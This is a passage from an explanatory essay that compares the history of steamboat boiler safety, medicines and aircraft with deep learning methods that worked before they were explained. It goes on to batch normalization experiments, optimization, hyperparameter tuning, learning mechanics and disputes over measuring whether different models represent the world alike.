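| 1845–1852 | 0.9 |
| 1853–1860 | 0.2 |

Much of the early improvement came before the Franklin Institute had published anything. Langlois and colleagues attribute it largely to countless small changes by boilermakers, mechanics and crews. One of the most important was the "doctor pump", which came shortly before 1852 and could feed the boiler while the boat stood still. Earlier water pumps ran off the main engine and stopped when the boat docked, so the water level fell while the fire kept burning, which is why most explosions happened at or near a landing. Operators had long known that explosions were associated with low water, though they could not explain why.

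This is evidence for LeCun's side. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) claims that technology running ahead of science has "always" brought more risk and accidents until science and engineering caught up. High-pressure steam did bring new dangers, but on the rivers practical people were reducing them from the beginning of the record. Their experiments also harmed passengers, who had not agreed to take part.

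Steamboat regulation helped when it set specific requirements and enforced them. Under an 1838 law, inspectors had no criteria to apply and were paid by a $5 fee from each boat's owner. Langlois and colleagues found no effect on explosions. An 1852 law required licensed engineers, a locked safety valve and a yearly test at one and a half times working pressure, and the U.S. Congress barred officials from issuing papers to a passenger steamer until it complied. A supporter wrote in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* that no passenger had died on the Mississippi and its tributaries since the law took effect on January 1, 1853. Figures from Langlois and colleagues imply that explosions killed about ten people, including crew, in all of 1853, down from about 240 in 1852.

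Langlois and colleagues estimated what would have happened without the law by extending the earlier trend. For 1853 they expected 0.95 explosions per 100 million person-miles, and the actual rate was 0.22. By 1860 the expected rate had fallen to 0.37, and the actual rate was 0.22. Part of the law's effect may therefore have been to bring forward improvements that would have come anyway. Better pumps and gauges were also spreading at the time, so the statistics cannot fully isolate the law's effect.

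The yearly test worked without a full theory of explosions because it measured strength directly. The pull on the iron around a cylindrical boiler is roughly

stress = steam pressure × radius ÷ thickness of the iron

In a common steamboat boiler, 42 inches across with iron a quarter of an inch thick, each pound of steam pressure adds 84 pounds per square inch of stress to the iron. If corrosion eats away half the thickness, the stress doubles, and the boiler may burst at a pressure it used to withstand. Inspectors tested boilers by filling them with water and pumping up the pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler would normally leak or crack without exploding violently.

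A test of strength also suited a problem with many causes. Marten collected records of 1,046 explosions, which had killed 4,076 people. He could not assign a cause to 397 of them. Of the other 649, he attributed 145 to wear and corrosion, 137 to excessive pressure, 125 to faulty construction or neglected repairs, 119 to collapsed internal tubes and 114 mainly to low water. The remaining nine had outside causes such as lightning. Eliminating any one of these causes would have prevented less than a quarter of the 649 explosions.

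Controlled experiments helped with some of the causes. In 1858 Fairbairn collapsed iron tubes with external water pressure and found that longer tubes were considerably weaker. He then proposed supporting tubes with stiff iron rings. Two rings divide a 24-foot tube into three 8-foot lengths, which triples its strength if strength is inversely proportional to length. Fairbairn had wanted his Manchester boiler inspection association to study such principles, but his more practical colleagues refused, so he did the work separately.

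Leveson puts more weight on standards and their enforcement. She writes that explosions fell dramatically in Britain after it enforced high standards in the late nineteenth century, and she compares 1905 deaths from boiler explosions, which were 14 in Britain and 383 in the United States. These are totals, not rates per boiler. Bartrip's account also complicates her explanation. Deaths from British land boilers began to decline around 1870, falling from about 71 a year in the 1860s to 33 in 1885. The Boiler Explosions Act came only in 1882, and it provided for inquiries after explosions but did not require boilers to be inspected. Private inspectors covered fewer than a fifth of boilers in 1870. Bartrip suggests that stronger steel, better riveting, private inspection and more careful operators may all have contributed, but he finds the decline hard to explain.

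Britain's experience with boilers also shows that practice does not automatically make a technology safer. From about 1840 to 1869, deaths from land boilers rose faster than the horsepower of the engines they powered, though some of the increase is due to better record-keeping.

The best-supported explanations are experiment, inspection and the slow improvement of the craft. Leveson is probably right that safe high-pressure engines needed more scientific knowledge than low-pressure ones, but much of that knowledge was about the strength of iron. Thermodynamics, the theory in LeCun's example, describes the limit on how much work an engine can get from heat, and nobody could use it to calculate when a rusty seam would fail.

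### Medicines and aircraft

Medicine has better examples of practice running ahead of theory with tolerable harm. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but no one knew how it reduced pain and inflammation until 1971, when the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it blocks the production of substances called prostaglandins. By then, aspirin had helped millions of people. However, health officials did not warn until the early 1980s that it could put children with flu or chickenpox at risk of Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness. Researchers found this risk by comparing children with and without the illness, not from knowing how aspirin works.

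Anesthesia is a less reassuring case because patients died while doctors were learning to use it. William Morton publicly demonstrated ether in Boston in 1846, and scientists still cannot fully explain how general anesthetics cause unconsciousness. In January 1848, about two months after the Edinburgh doctor James Young Simpson introduced chloroform, 15-year-old Hannah Greener died under it during a minor operation on her toe. The physician John Snow studied such deaths and designed an inhaler to control the dose. Doctors eventually made anesthetics much safer through careful dosing and monitoring. Surgeons could tolerate the risk partly because the alternative was surgery without pain relief, and partly because a bad reaction harmed only one patient at a time.

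LeCun's claim about the airplane is about half right. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, before aerodynamic theory was mature enough to calculate a wing's lift accurately. But George Cayley had distinguished lift, drag and thrust about a century earlier, and the Wrights had run controlled experiments on some 200 small wing shapes in a wind tunnel in 1901, after their gliders produced less lift than published tables predicted.

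The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, shows that a mature theory is not enough either. When one broke up over the Mediterranean in January 1954, engineers could not identify the cause, so they modified everything they thought might be responsible. Flights resumed in March, and another Comet broke up in April. Investigators then put a fuselage in a water tank and pressurized it repeatedly until the metal cracked. Engineers already knew about metal fatigue, but the designers had badly overestimated how long the cabin would last. The first repairs failed, as the valves and plugs on boilers had, because nobody knew what was wrong.

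LeCun's other examples are mixed. Radio came before information theory, but James Clerk Maxwell had predicted radio waves in the 1860s, decades before anyone sent a message with them. This fits Gilbert's objection in VentureBeat that such engineering was historically "built atop natural science". Alan Turing described a general computing machine in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one. Even Watt, as Leveson notes, had learned about latent heat from the chemist Joseph Black. The telescope fits LeCun's pattern better, but it is little help in judging safety because a bad telescope seldom hurts anyone.

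### When failures can teach

Practice has run ahead of theory with tolerable harm mostly when failures were small, frequent, visible, and traceable to a cause, and when people had time to correct the problem before the next failure. Low-pressure steam came close to meeting these conditions, because its boilers seldom exploded. Anesthetists could see a patient stop breathing and change the dose for the next patient. Steamboat explosions were frequent and obvious, but each could kill dozens of people and destroy the evidence of its cause. The United States had no effective federal law on steamboat safety until 1852, 36 years after the first American steamboat explosion. Reye's syndrome was so rare that decades of ordinary aspirin use did not reveal the link between the two.

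The people who can make the correction also need a reason to make it. British juries routinely called boiler explosions accidental, and injured workers had little chance of winning damages. A boilermaker told Parliament that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt by the explosion". Owners could profit from running a dangerous boiler while other people bore most of the risk.

Engineers can learn from inspections instead of disasters if they can recognize danger before a failure. By 1888, according to the handbook *Steam*, one American insurer's inspectors had found 93,022 dangerous defects in nearly 800,000 boilers, and each defect was a chance to learn something without an explosion. But in most complex systems, the signs of danger are much less obvious than a thin boiler plate.

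When engineers understand a technology poorly, they can also keep a design simple enough to check. Leveson contrasts two computerized systems for shutting down nuclear reactors in an emergency. The one at Ontario Hydro in Canada had about 6,000 lines of code, and its engineers could verify it with formal methods as well as testing. The system under review for Britain's Sizewell B reactor had 100,000 lines, too many for formal methods. She recommends the approach of Elihu Thomson, an electrical engineer who responded to the dangers of high voltage by designing safety devices, while Thomas Edison campaigned against it. This seems a sensible compromise between Watt and Trevithick, but in her own history boilers had safety devices too, and engineers did not understand the hazard well enough to make them work.

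None of this helps much when a single failure would be intolerable. Leveson argues that as systems become more destructive, engineers must put more effort into "preventing the first one". It is therefore more important whether AI systems fail in ways that let engineers learn gradually than whether inventions usually come before theories.

A few remembered cases cannot settle whether practice can safely run ahead of theory. LeCun chose inventions that succeeded, while Leveson chose one whose accidents resembled those she feared from software. Exploding steamboats made headlines, but a technology that harms people slowly may leave no comparable record, and such lists rarely include dangerous ideas that their inventors abandoned. They also could not include an invention that destroyed the society that built it, since nobody there would be left to record it. The cases can disprove a universal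 rule, but they are not enough to estimate the risk of a new technology, especially one whose worst failure has no precedent.

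## Experiments on deep learning methods that worked before they were explained

The Franklin Institute burst boilers on purpose to find out why they exploded. Experiments of this kind are much cheaper to run on neural networks, and by May 2018 a group at MIT had tried something similar on batch normalization, the subject of Rahimi's most telling complaint.

### What batch normalization does

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced the technique at Google. In two steps, the computer replaces each value x that a unit produces, using the mean, μ, and variance, σ², of that unit's values across the batch:

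x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

y = γx̂ + β

The tiny number ε prevents division by zero, and the computer learns γ and β along with the weights. For the values 2, 4 and 6, the second step undoes the first if γ is 1.63 (their standard deviation) and β is 4 (their mean), so normalizing does not restrict what the network can compute. After training, the computer uses fixed averages in place of each batch's mean and variance, because otherwise the label for one picture could depend on the other pictures in its batch.

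Ioffe and Szegedy understood parts of batch normalization well. Suppose a unit adds a learned number, b, to its values just before normalization subtracts their mean. If the gradient calculation leaves out the subtraction, gradient descent may raise b to reduce the loss, but the subtraction cancels the increase. The loss stays the same, so gradient descent raises b again, and b grows indefinitely. Ioffe and Szegedy had seen similar runaway growth in early experiments, and they fixed it by including the normalization in the gradient calculation.

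With batch normalization, a leading image classifier reached its old accuracy in one-fourteenth of the training steps. Ioffe and Szegedy attributed this to a reduction in internal covariate shift. Their explanation is plausible, since later layers have to readjust whenever the shift occurs, but they never specified how to measure the shift. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) uses this as an example of speculation presented as explanation, and quotes a later paper that called the problem "well-known".

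### Bringing the shift back

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, trained three versions of a standard image network: one without batch normalization, one with it, and one with random noise added right after each batch normalization step. The noise altered the mean and spread of every unit's values, and its distribution changed at every training step. If batch normalization worked by keeping distributions steady, the noise should have removed its benefit.

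The noisy network trained about as well as the one with ordinary batch normalization and much better than the one without, even though its distributions were less steady than those of either. A defender of the old explanation could point out that the next batch normalization step removes part of the disturbance, and that the same noise stopped the plain network from training at all. But the layer directly after the noise still learned, despite receiving unsteady inputs.

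Santurkar and colleagues also tried a definition of the shift closer to what matters for training. They compared a layer's gradient before and after updating all the earlier layers. By this measure, networks with batch normalization had as much shift as plain ones, or more. In a 25-layer linear network, there was almost no shift without batch normalization, but adding it made the two gradients nearly uncorrelated.

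The experiment therefore undercut the explanation for batch normalization but not the method itself. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) concludes that internal covariate shift "seems not to be a valid explanation" and adds that researchers make thousands of similarly vague claims every year. The mistake seems to have done little damage in the three years before the experiment, because engineers didn't need the explanation to know whether a network worked. They could check its accuracy on new pictures.

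### The search for a better explanation

Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization makes the loss smoother. A gradient describes the slope of the loss at one point, so it is a good guide to a long step only if the slope stays similar along the way. They found that early in training, the gradient changed nearly 100 times less along a step when the network had batch normalization. This would explain why batch normalization lets engineers use larger learning rates. Other ways of rescaling a unit's values smoothed the loss and sped up training about as well, even though they do not keep the distributions of those values steady.

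They supported this account with theorems, but the one stating that, under a mild condition, batch normalization brings the best weights closer to wherever training starts was wrong. Dannemann and Junike (2025) refuted it in *Batch normalization does not improve initialization* with a counterexample that uses a single unit and three data points. Without normalization, the best pair of weights is (1, 3). With it, the best pairs are positive multiples of (5, 3). If training starts at (1, 3), the plain unit already has its best weights, but the normalized one does not. The paper's title overstates this result, since one counterexample shows only that the advantage isn't guaranteed. The result also doesn't affect the measurements of smoothness.

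*Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) attributes batch normalization's speed to training the length and direction of the weights separately. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) proves that normalization can greatly lower a bound on how steeply the loss can change, in one example by a factor of about 10^25. These accounts may all be partly right, but *Stable Coresets via Posterior Sampling* (2025) still describes a full theoretical understanding of normalization's stabilizing effect as an open question.

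A simple experiment has shown that some networks can do without normalization. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, use layer normalization, a relative of batch normalization that computes the mean and variance across the units for one piece of text instead of across a batch. In *Transformers without Normalization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) plotted the inputs to these normalization layers against their outputs and found S-shaped curves in the deeper layers. About 99 percent of values fell on the straight middle part of the curve, while the layers squashed the few extreme ones.

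Looking closely at the normalization layers in a working system led Zhu and colleagues, who include LeCun, to replace them with an S-shaped function, tanh(αx), where α is a learned number. The function uses no mean or variance. In language models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights, the final training loss came within 0.01 of the original. They suspect that normalization helps mainly by taming extreme values. In a follow-up, *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025), researchers searched through many such functions by trial and error and found one that did better than normalization.

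The original explanation was a poor guide to how changes to the method would turn out. Someone who believed it would probably have expected the noisy network, the alternative rescalings and the S-shaped function all to fail.

### Why gradient descent stalls

Rahimi's complaint about gradient descent is easier to explain, because a bowl with two directions reproduces the main effect. Suppose the loss is

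loss = ½ (x² + 0.00001 y²)

The curvature is 1 in the x direction and 0.00001 in the y direction. The best point is (0, 0), and training starts at (1, 1) with a learning rate of 1. Each step multiplies x by 1 − 1 = 0 and y by 1 − 0.00001 = 0.99999.

| Steps | Error in x | Error in y | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.500005 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.99999 | 0.000005 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.905 | 0.0000041 |
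| 230,000 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.00000005 |

The error in the steep direction vanishes in one step, but the error in the shallow direction is still about 90 percent of its original size after 10,000 steps and takes about 230,000 steps to fall tenfold. A much larger learning rate would not help, because above 2 the error in x grows with every step. The loss would drop 100,000-fold in the first step and then appear to stop falling.

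Rahimi and Recht's published notebook, *Gradient Descent Doesn't Find a Local Minimum in a Two Layer Linear Net*, describes a similar picture. In runs of 3,000 steps, the loss fell by a few orders of magnitude but did not reach zero. The notebook calls this "an optimization floor, not a statistical floor", since more data would not help. In the bowl, 3,000 steps leave 97 percent of the shallow error, so what looks like a floor may be a very gentle slope. (A two-layer network is not a simple bowl, and its curvature changes during training.)

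A method that divides each part of the gradient by the curvature in that direction would reach the bottom of this bowl in one step. But a network with a billion weights has a billion times a billion curvatures, counting the interactions between weights, so engineers often find it more practical to reshape the bowl. In a linear model with uncorrelated inputs, trained to minimize half the average squared error, the curvature for each weight is the average square of its input. Rescaling the inputs so that these averages are all 1 lets gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 finish in one step. Ioffe and Szegedy knew that rescaling a network's inputs speeds up training, and they extended the idea to its internal layers. The curvature argument is exact only for the linear model, but it is better grounded than their argument about shifting distributions.

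The shallow direction can also represent something rare. If an input is 1 in one example out of 100,000 and 0 in the rest, its average square is 0.00001. After 10,000 steps of plain gradient descent, the linear model would still be almost completely wrong about the rare case, but this error would barely affect the average loss. Optimizers such as Adam reduce this problem by taking relatively larger steps for weights with small gradients. Still, a low average loss is weak evidence that a network has learned what to do in rare situations.

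### Checks on claimed advances

*Winner's Curse?* (2018), which Rahimi wrote with D. Sculley, Jasper Snoek and Alex Wiltschko, argued that empirical rigor in the field may not have kept up with empirical progress, and that this had sometimes slowed progress. The title borrows a term from auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Likewise, the method with the best published score may be the one that had the most luck or tuning.

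Tuning means choosing settings, called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) tested how much tuning mattered. They compared the LSTM, a 1997 design for processing sequences such as text, with two 2016 designs that had better published results: the recurrent highway network and a design produced by an automated search. An automatic tuner tried on the order of 1,500 combinations of settings for a model. Scores are in perplexity, where 60 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words.

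| Design | Earlier published perplexity | After re-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Design found by automated search | 64.0 | 59.7 |

These models had 24 million to 28 million weights, and the text came from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection. The LSTM, the oldest design, went from last place to first. Melis and colleagues acknowledged that their set-up might favor LSTMs, but thought it more likely that the inventors of the highway network had tuned their own design more thoroughly. On a second collection of text the LSTM won by a wider margin, and on a third the designs were closely matched.

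Melis and colleagues also measured the fragility that Rahimi complained about. When they retrained a model from the same random starting point, differences in the order of arithmetic operations changed the result almost as much as changing the starting point did. Together, the two effects amounted to only about 0.4 points of perplexity. They judged a gap of 1.0 to be reliable, so their main result, the LSTM's modest lead, held despite this variation.

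Lipton and Steinhardt cited this study when they described four bad habits in machine-learning papers: presenting speculation as explanation, failing to identify what caused an improvement, using mathematics to impress, and choosing misleading words, such as "reading comprehension" for success on one dataset. They said their own papers had these habits too. One of their examples is the paper that introduced Adam. It contains a theorem about convex losses, although engineers mostly use Adam on losses that are not convex. Other researchers later found that the proof was incorrect, but people kept using Adam because it worked.

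These criticisms describe the field as it was in 2017 and 2018. Transformers have since displaced all three designs that Melis and colleagues compared. Pineau, who had described the problem at the Princeton meeting, led the report on NeurIPS's 2019 reproducibility program. In *Data Science at the Singularity*, Donoho (2023) writes that researchers can now often rerun another team's experiment within minutes, which makes many mistakes easier to find. But rerunning the code only confirms a score, and someone still has to notice if the competing method was badly tuned. *pAI/MSc* (2026), a paper on machine-learning theory research, cites a 2024 study that attributes overoptimism about machine learning in fluid dynamics to weak comparisons and biased reporting.

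### Learning mechanics

It would be impractical to train a model with hundreds of billions of weights 1,500 times to choose its settings, so developers now have a financial reason to want a theory. Simon and colleagues believe one is emerging. They call it learning mechanics, by analogy with branches of physics, and point to five lines of work.

One line of research studies networks simple enough to solve exactly, including deep linear networks, the type Rahimi used to show gradient descent stalling. With suitable data and starting weights, mathematicians can calculate the whole course of training, and they find that the network learns the strongest relationships between inputs and outputs first and the weaker ones later. The central result dates from 2014, three years before Rahimi's talk.

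Theorists also study what happens as layers become infinitely wide. Depending on how they scale the starting weights, the network's representations either hardly change during training or adapt to the data. A third approach is to look for simple laws in measurements, such as scaling laws and the tendency of sharpness to hover around 2 divided by the learning rate. Another regularity is that late in a classifier's training, the representations of each class bunch together, and the centers of the bunches end up equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle if there are three classes.

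The remaining lines of research deal with hyperparameters and with regularities that appear across many kinds of network. Two quite different designs for image recognition perform about equally well when given the same computing power, data and training recipe, much as the re-tuned language models did. Different designs of image generator can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Different models also have similar representations, another regularity that the theory would need to explain.

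### Learning rates that transfer

Theory has most clearly changed practice in how engineers set the learning rate. They used to find that the best rate for a small network was too high for a wider one.

With Adam, a network ten times wider needs about a tenth of the learning rate in its hidden layers, because a training step shifts a unit's output more when the unit has more inputs. A unit with n inputs multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. The weights start out random, so the terms partly cancel and the sum grows only like √n. But a training step moves the weights in a coordinated way, so their effects on the sum add up in proportion to n. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate. If the inputs are about 1 in size and the learning rate is 0.001, a single step can shift the output of a unit with 1,000 inputs by about 1, and that of a unit with 10,000 inputs by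 about 10.

Yang and Hu developed this type of reasoning into a set of rules for scaling a network's starting weights and learning rates, known as maximal update parameterization or μP. In an experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce, the best base learning rate for transformers stayed nearly constant under μP as the networks grew wider, but decreased under the usual scheme. Engineers can therefore tune a small model, which takes less compute, and use the same settings for a large one. However, the theory describes the limit of infinite width and does not fully explain why the best settings stabilize at the much smaller widths that engineers use.

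Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to provide "rigorous foundations for AI safety work", but its focus on averages limits its use there. Suppose a fault raises a model's loss by 10 on one input in 100,000. The average loss rises by only 0.0001, which nobody would notice on a graph. A theory could predict the average loss almost perfectly and still miss the fault, even if that input is a request for help with a weapon.

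*Quick Paper Review*, a critical review on the forum LessWrong, accepts that there will be some theory but doubts that it will be broad or useful. According to the reviewer, learning mechanics has mostly explained known results, and deep learning engineers say that academic theories of this kind have not helped them with large language models. The reviewer treats μP as the exception but adds that people could have derived such rules from experiments or toy models. This objection is weak, because a toy model that yields a useful rule is close to the "simple theorems" that Rahimi asked for.

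The reviewer's point about auditing is stronger. Learning mechanics offers "no hope" of understanding the algorithm a particular network has learned, so an auditor could not use it to check one model for a dangerous behavior. Simon and colleagues largely agree. They compare their theory to physics and leave the mechanisms inside trained models to mechanistic interpretability, which they compare to biology. They hope their work will give mechanistic interpretability firmer foundations, for instance by defining what a learned feature is.

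In the comments, a reader argued that sophisticated theories of training have been of so little use for the largest models that the missing explanation probably lies in the data. The reviewer was not persuaded, because a network's design and training also affect how it generalizes, and saw no guarantee that a theory of data would be more useful. Simon and colleagues think both kinds of theory are necessary. They suggest that if the structure inside trained networks mainly reflects their data, researchers who study networks may ultimately be studying the data and the processes that produced it.

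## Measurements of whether different models represent the world alike

If the structure inside trained networks mainly reflects their data, networks of quite different designs that learn about the same world should develop similar representations. Researchers can check this without first explaining why training works. But they need a formula to score similarity, and they have disagreed since 2024 about which formula to use and what its results mean.

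### Two ways to score similarity

Mutual nearest-neighbor overlap, or mKNN, compares lists of neighbors. For each input i, the computer finds the k inputs whose representations are closest to it in network A, and calls this list N_A(i). It does the same for network B. The score is the share of neighbors that the two lists have in common, averaged over all n inputs:

mKNN = (1/n) × sum over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

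The bars denote the number of inputs on both lists, so a score of 1 means every input has the same k neighbors in both networks.

The toy networks that represented a cat, a dog and a truck illustrate this with k = 1. In network A, the cat's nearest neighbor is the dog, and the dog's and the truck's are both the cat. Network B is a rotated copy of A, so its neighbors are the same and the two score 1. In network C, the cat's nearest neighbor is the truck, but the dog's and the truck's are still the cat. A and C therefore match on two of the three pictures and score 0.67. This is a high score for two networks that differ on whether a cat is more like a dog or a truck, and it is partly due to the tiny test set. Each picture has only two possible neighbors, so an unrelated network would match half the time by chance.

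Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, uses every pair of inputs. The computer subtracts the average representation from each input's representation. It then fills a table K, in which the entry K_ij is the inner product of the representations of inputs i and j (it multiplies their matching numbers and adds the results). A second table, L, does the same for the other network, and

CKA = sum of K_ij L_ij / √(sum of K_ij² × sum of L_ij²)

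where the sums include each input paired with itself. CKA works like a correlation between the two tables. It equals 1 if one arrangement is a rotated or uniformly enlarged copy of the other, so A and B again score 1. A and C score only 0.32, because CKA also takes account of how far apart the pictures are.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models that differed in design, training objective and training images. The models that could solve more of a standard set of visual tasks had more similar representations, while those of the weaker models varied more.

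They compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, using k = 10. The overlap rose roughly linearly with a language model's skill at predicting text. Better vision models also overlapped more with language models. The overlap was highest for CLIP, a vision model trained on pictures and captions together, and it fell after further training to classify pictures. Language models that overlapped more with vision models also tended to do better on tests of common sense and school mathematics.

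The overlap still reached only 0.16, so a picture and its caption shared, on average, fewer than two of their ten nearest neighbors. Unrelated networks would share about 0.1 neighbors. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference. They found that more detailed captions raised the score, so some of the gap comes from information that short captions leave out. Some of it may be permanent, because words may never fully convey a total solar eclipse and a belief in free speech is hard to photograph.

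Color is a simple and plausible case of convergence. Huh and colleagues made one arrangement of colors based on which ones appear near each other in photographs, and others based on language models trained on text. All of them roughly matched people's judgments of which colors are similar. The language models had no images to learn from, but the patterns in how people write about colors reflect how they see them.

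Huh and colleagues proposed three causes of convergence. The first is that fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves less room for networks to differ. The second is that a larger network is more likely to be able to express the best representation and to find it. The third is that training tends to favor simple solutions, and they suggest that this preference grows with network size. They also gave a mathematical argument for convergence in an idealized world. The trend across existing models cannot show which of these causes is responsible, because better models tend to be both larger and trained on more data. Huh and colleagues also mention that models may converge because researchers favor similar designs and often aim for human-like behavior.

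"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" reports that CKA, the first measure tried, showed only a "very weak trend", even among models of the same kind. The paper describes CKA as too strict for its purpose, since it may not matter exactly how similar a network's representations of an orange and Bill Gates are. That is reasonable, and the paper also reports results for other measures. But its hypothesis is that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and it relies on evidence that they increasingly match on which few inputs are closest to a given input.

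### Similarity that arises by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that CKA gives high scores to networks that have nothing in common, provided they are wide enough. (A network's width, d, is how many numbers it uses to represent an input.)

A short calculation shows why. Suppose that two networks give each of n inputs d random numbers, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. In the table K, an input's entry with itself is a sum of d squares, which comes to about d. The entry for two different inputs is a sum of d products with random signs, so its typical size is only √d. There are n entries of the first type and about n² of the second, which gives

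sum of K_ij² ≈ n d² + n² d

The table L has the same total. When the computer multiplies K by L entry by entry, the products for different inputs also have random signs and mostly cancel, but the n self-entries are large and positive in both tables and contribute n d². Hence

CKA ≈ n d² / (n d² + n² d) = d / (n + d)

In other words, each input resembles itself in both networks, and CKA counts this as agreement. The chance level of mKNN does not depend on width. Each of an input's ten neighbors in one network has a chance of 10 in 1,023 of being on the other network's list. With 1,024 inputs, the chance levels are:

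| Width of both networks | CKA by chance | mKNN by chance (k = 10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 128 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

The networks in the Platonic comparison had widths from about 0.2 to 8 times the number of inputs. Real representations have lower chance levels than random numbers do, because most of their variation lies in far fewer than d directions. But their chance levels also rise with width, and large language models are usually wider than small ones. When Gröger and colleagues passed the same inputs through unrelated random networks, CKA again rose with width.

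Depth adds another bias. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so researchers usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. A 24-layer network and a 32-layer network have 768 such pairs. Even if none of the layers are similar, the highest of 768 scores will tend to exceed the highest of four. Huszár made the same complaint in 2017 about researchers who try many variants and report the best one.

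Gröger and colleagues corrected for both biases with null calibration. They shuffled the captions, so that each picture had the wrong one, and repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. After several hundred shuffles, they found the threshold that chance scores exceed only about 5 percent of the time, and computed

calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

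with 0 for any score below the threshold. For example, a CKA of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if the threshold is 0.5. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 captioned pictures. They then calculated how strongly each measure still correlated with the language models' ability:

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
| --- | --- | --- |
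| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA (corrects for self-entries) | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

After calibration, all 204 pairs were still more alike than chance by either kind of measure. But calibration removed most of the evidence that better models are more alike in their overall geometry, while the trend in shared neighbors hardly changed. Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that concentrates on short distances and found no agreement after calibration. On their account, networks match in which inputs are neighbors but not in how close those neighbors are.

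They therefore proposed replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, which holds that networks are converging on shared local neighborhood relationships. This is a weaker claim, because two networks with the same overall geometry must have the same neighborhoods, but the reverse is not true. They found a similar pattern when they compared language models with video models.

### Bigger test sets

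The surviving claim depends on what counts as local. Ten neighbors out of 1,024 inputs are the nearest 1 percent, but in a collection that small they may not be very near, and the closest match to a picture of a red sports car might be a picture of a bus.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the original 1,024 captioned pictures as queries but searched for their neighbors in much larger collections. They mainly compared DINOv2, a vision model trained on unlabeled pictures, with the language model OpenLLaMA. With 1,024 candidates, the overlap between the two models' neighbors was 0.135 for the 10 nearest neighbors and 0.058 for the single nearest neighbor. With 15 million candidates, it fell to 0.008 and 0.001.

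In the larger collections each network finds better neighbors, but different networks often find different ones. A vision model may match a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one that mentions the same make, and both choices are sensible. When Koepke and colleagues inspected the matches that remained in the largest collections, most were near-duplicates that their filters had missed.

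Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 under the same conditions, so a larger collection does not by itself make the score collapse. The overlap between vision and language models also held steady when k grew with the collection to cover the nearest 1 percent. With a million candidates, the trend for better language models to overlap more with vision models disappeared at k = 10 but returned when k covered 1 percent. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share coarse categories but organize the finer details differently. If so, the "local" agreement that remained after calibration was also coarse.

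They looked at the shared structure more closely with ImageNet pictures and detailed captions written by an AI model. One of their measures ranked all the distances between inputs in each network and correlated the two rankings. Vision models from two different families scored about 0.82. The similarity between vision and language models was only 51 to 58 percent of the similarity among vision models. It was 83 to 92 percent when measured by CKA, which depends mostly on the few directions in which representations vary most. Longer captions increased the similarity only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing details in the captions do not explain the whole gap.

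One of their results fits the contrast between coarse and fine less neatly. When they ranked distances only among pictures of the same class, such as one breed of dog, the agreement between vision and language models reached 77 to 85 percent of the level among vision models. That percentage is higher than for the full set of distances, so the two kinds of model do share some fine detail.

Koepke and colleagues also used 55 language models to check whether the original trend had continued. When they measured ability by tests of knowledge and reasoning, the overlap with DINOv2 leveled off. A line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' overlap less accurately than guessing their average overlap would have. The trend partly continued when they used tests closer to plain text prediction. All the vision models in this check were versions of DINOv2, so the leveling off may reflect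 a limit of those models, and better vision and language models might still converge.

This study exposed a flaw in the measure. Pictures and captions can each have many valid matches. When Koepke and colleagues gave each picture several captions, the overlap fell even though the networks had not changed, because a caption's nearest neighbors were now other captions of the same picture. They treat this as a limitation of the method, not as evidence against convergence.

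Coarse similarity between models may be the wrong thing to measure for a safety claim. Two networks could both place a photograph of an injured person among photographs of people, but only one might group it with other injuries rather than with people asleep. An overlap score based on the nearest 1 percent of a small, varied collection would barely reflect this difference.

### Shared links and shared distances

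Gröger and colleagues had compared local measures, which use only lists of nearby inputs, with global measures, which use the numerical distances among all inputs. These measures differ both in whether they are local or global and in whether they use distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) set out to separate these two differences.

You et al. needed a global measure that ignores distances, so they used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs. A tree for 1,024 inputs has 1,023 links. The score is the share of links that appear in both networks' trees, regardless of length. After calibration, this score rose with model size much as mKNN did, and the two had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 model pairs. They concluded that convergence extends beyond local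 neighborhoods to global structure.

They then required the distances to agree as well. Each shared neighbor or link now counted only in part, with a weight of

weight = exp(−|log(distance in A / distance in B)| / τ)

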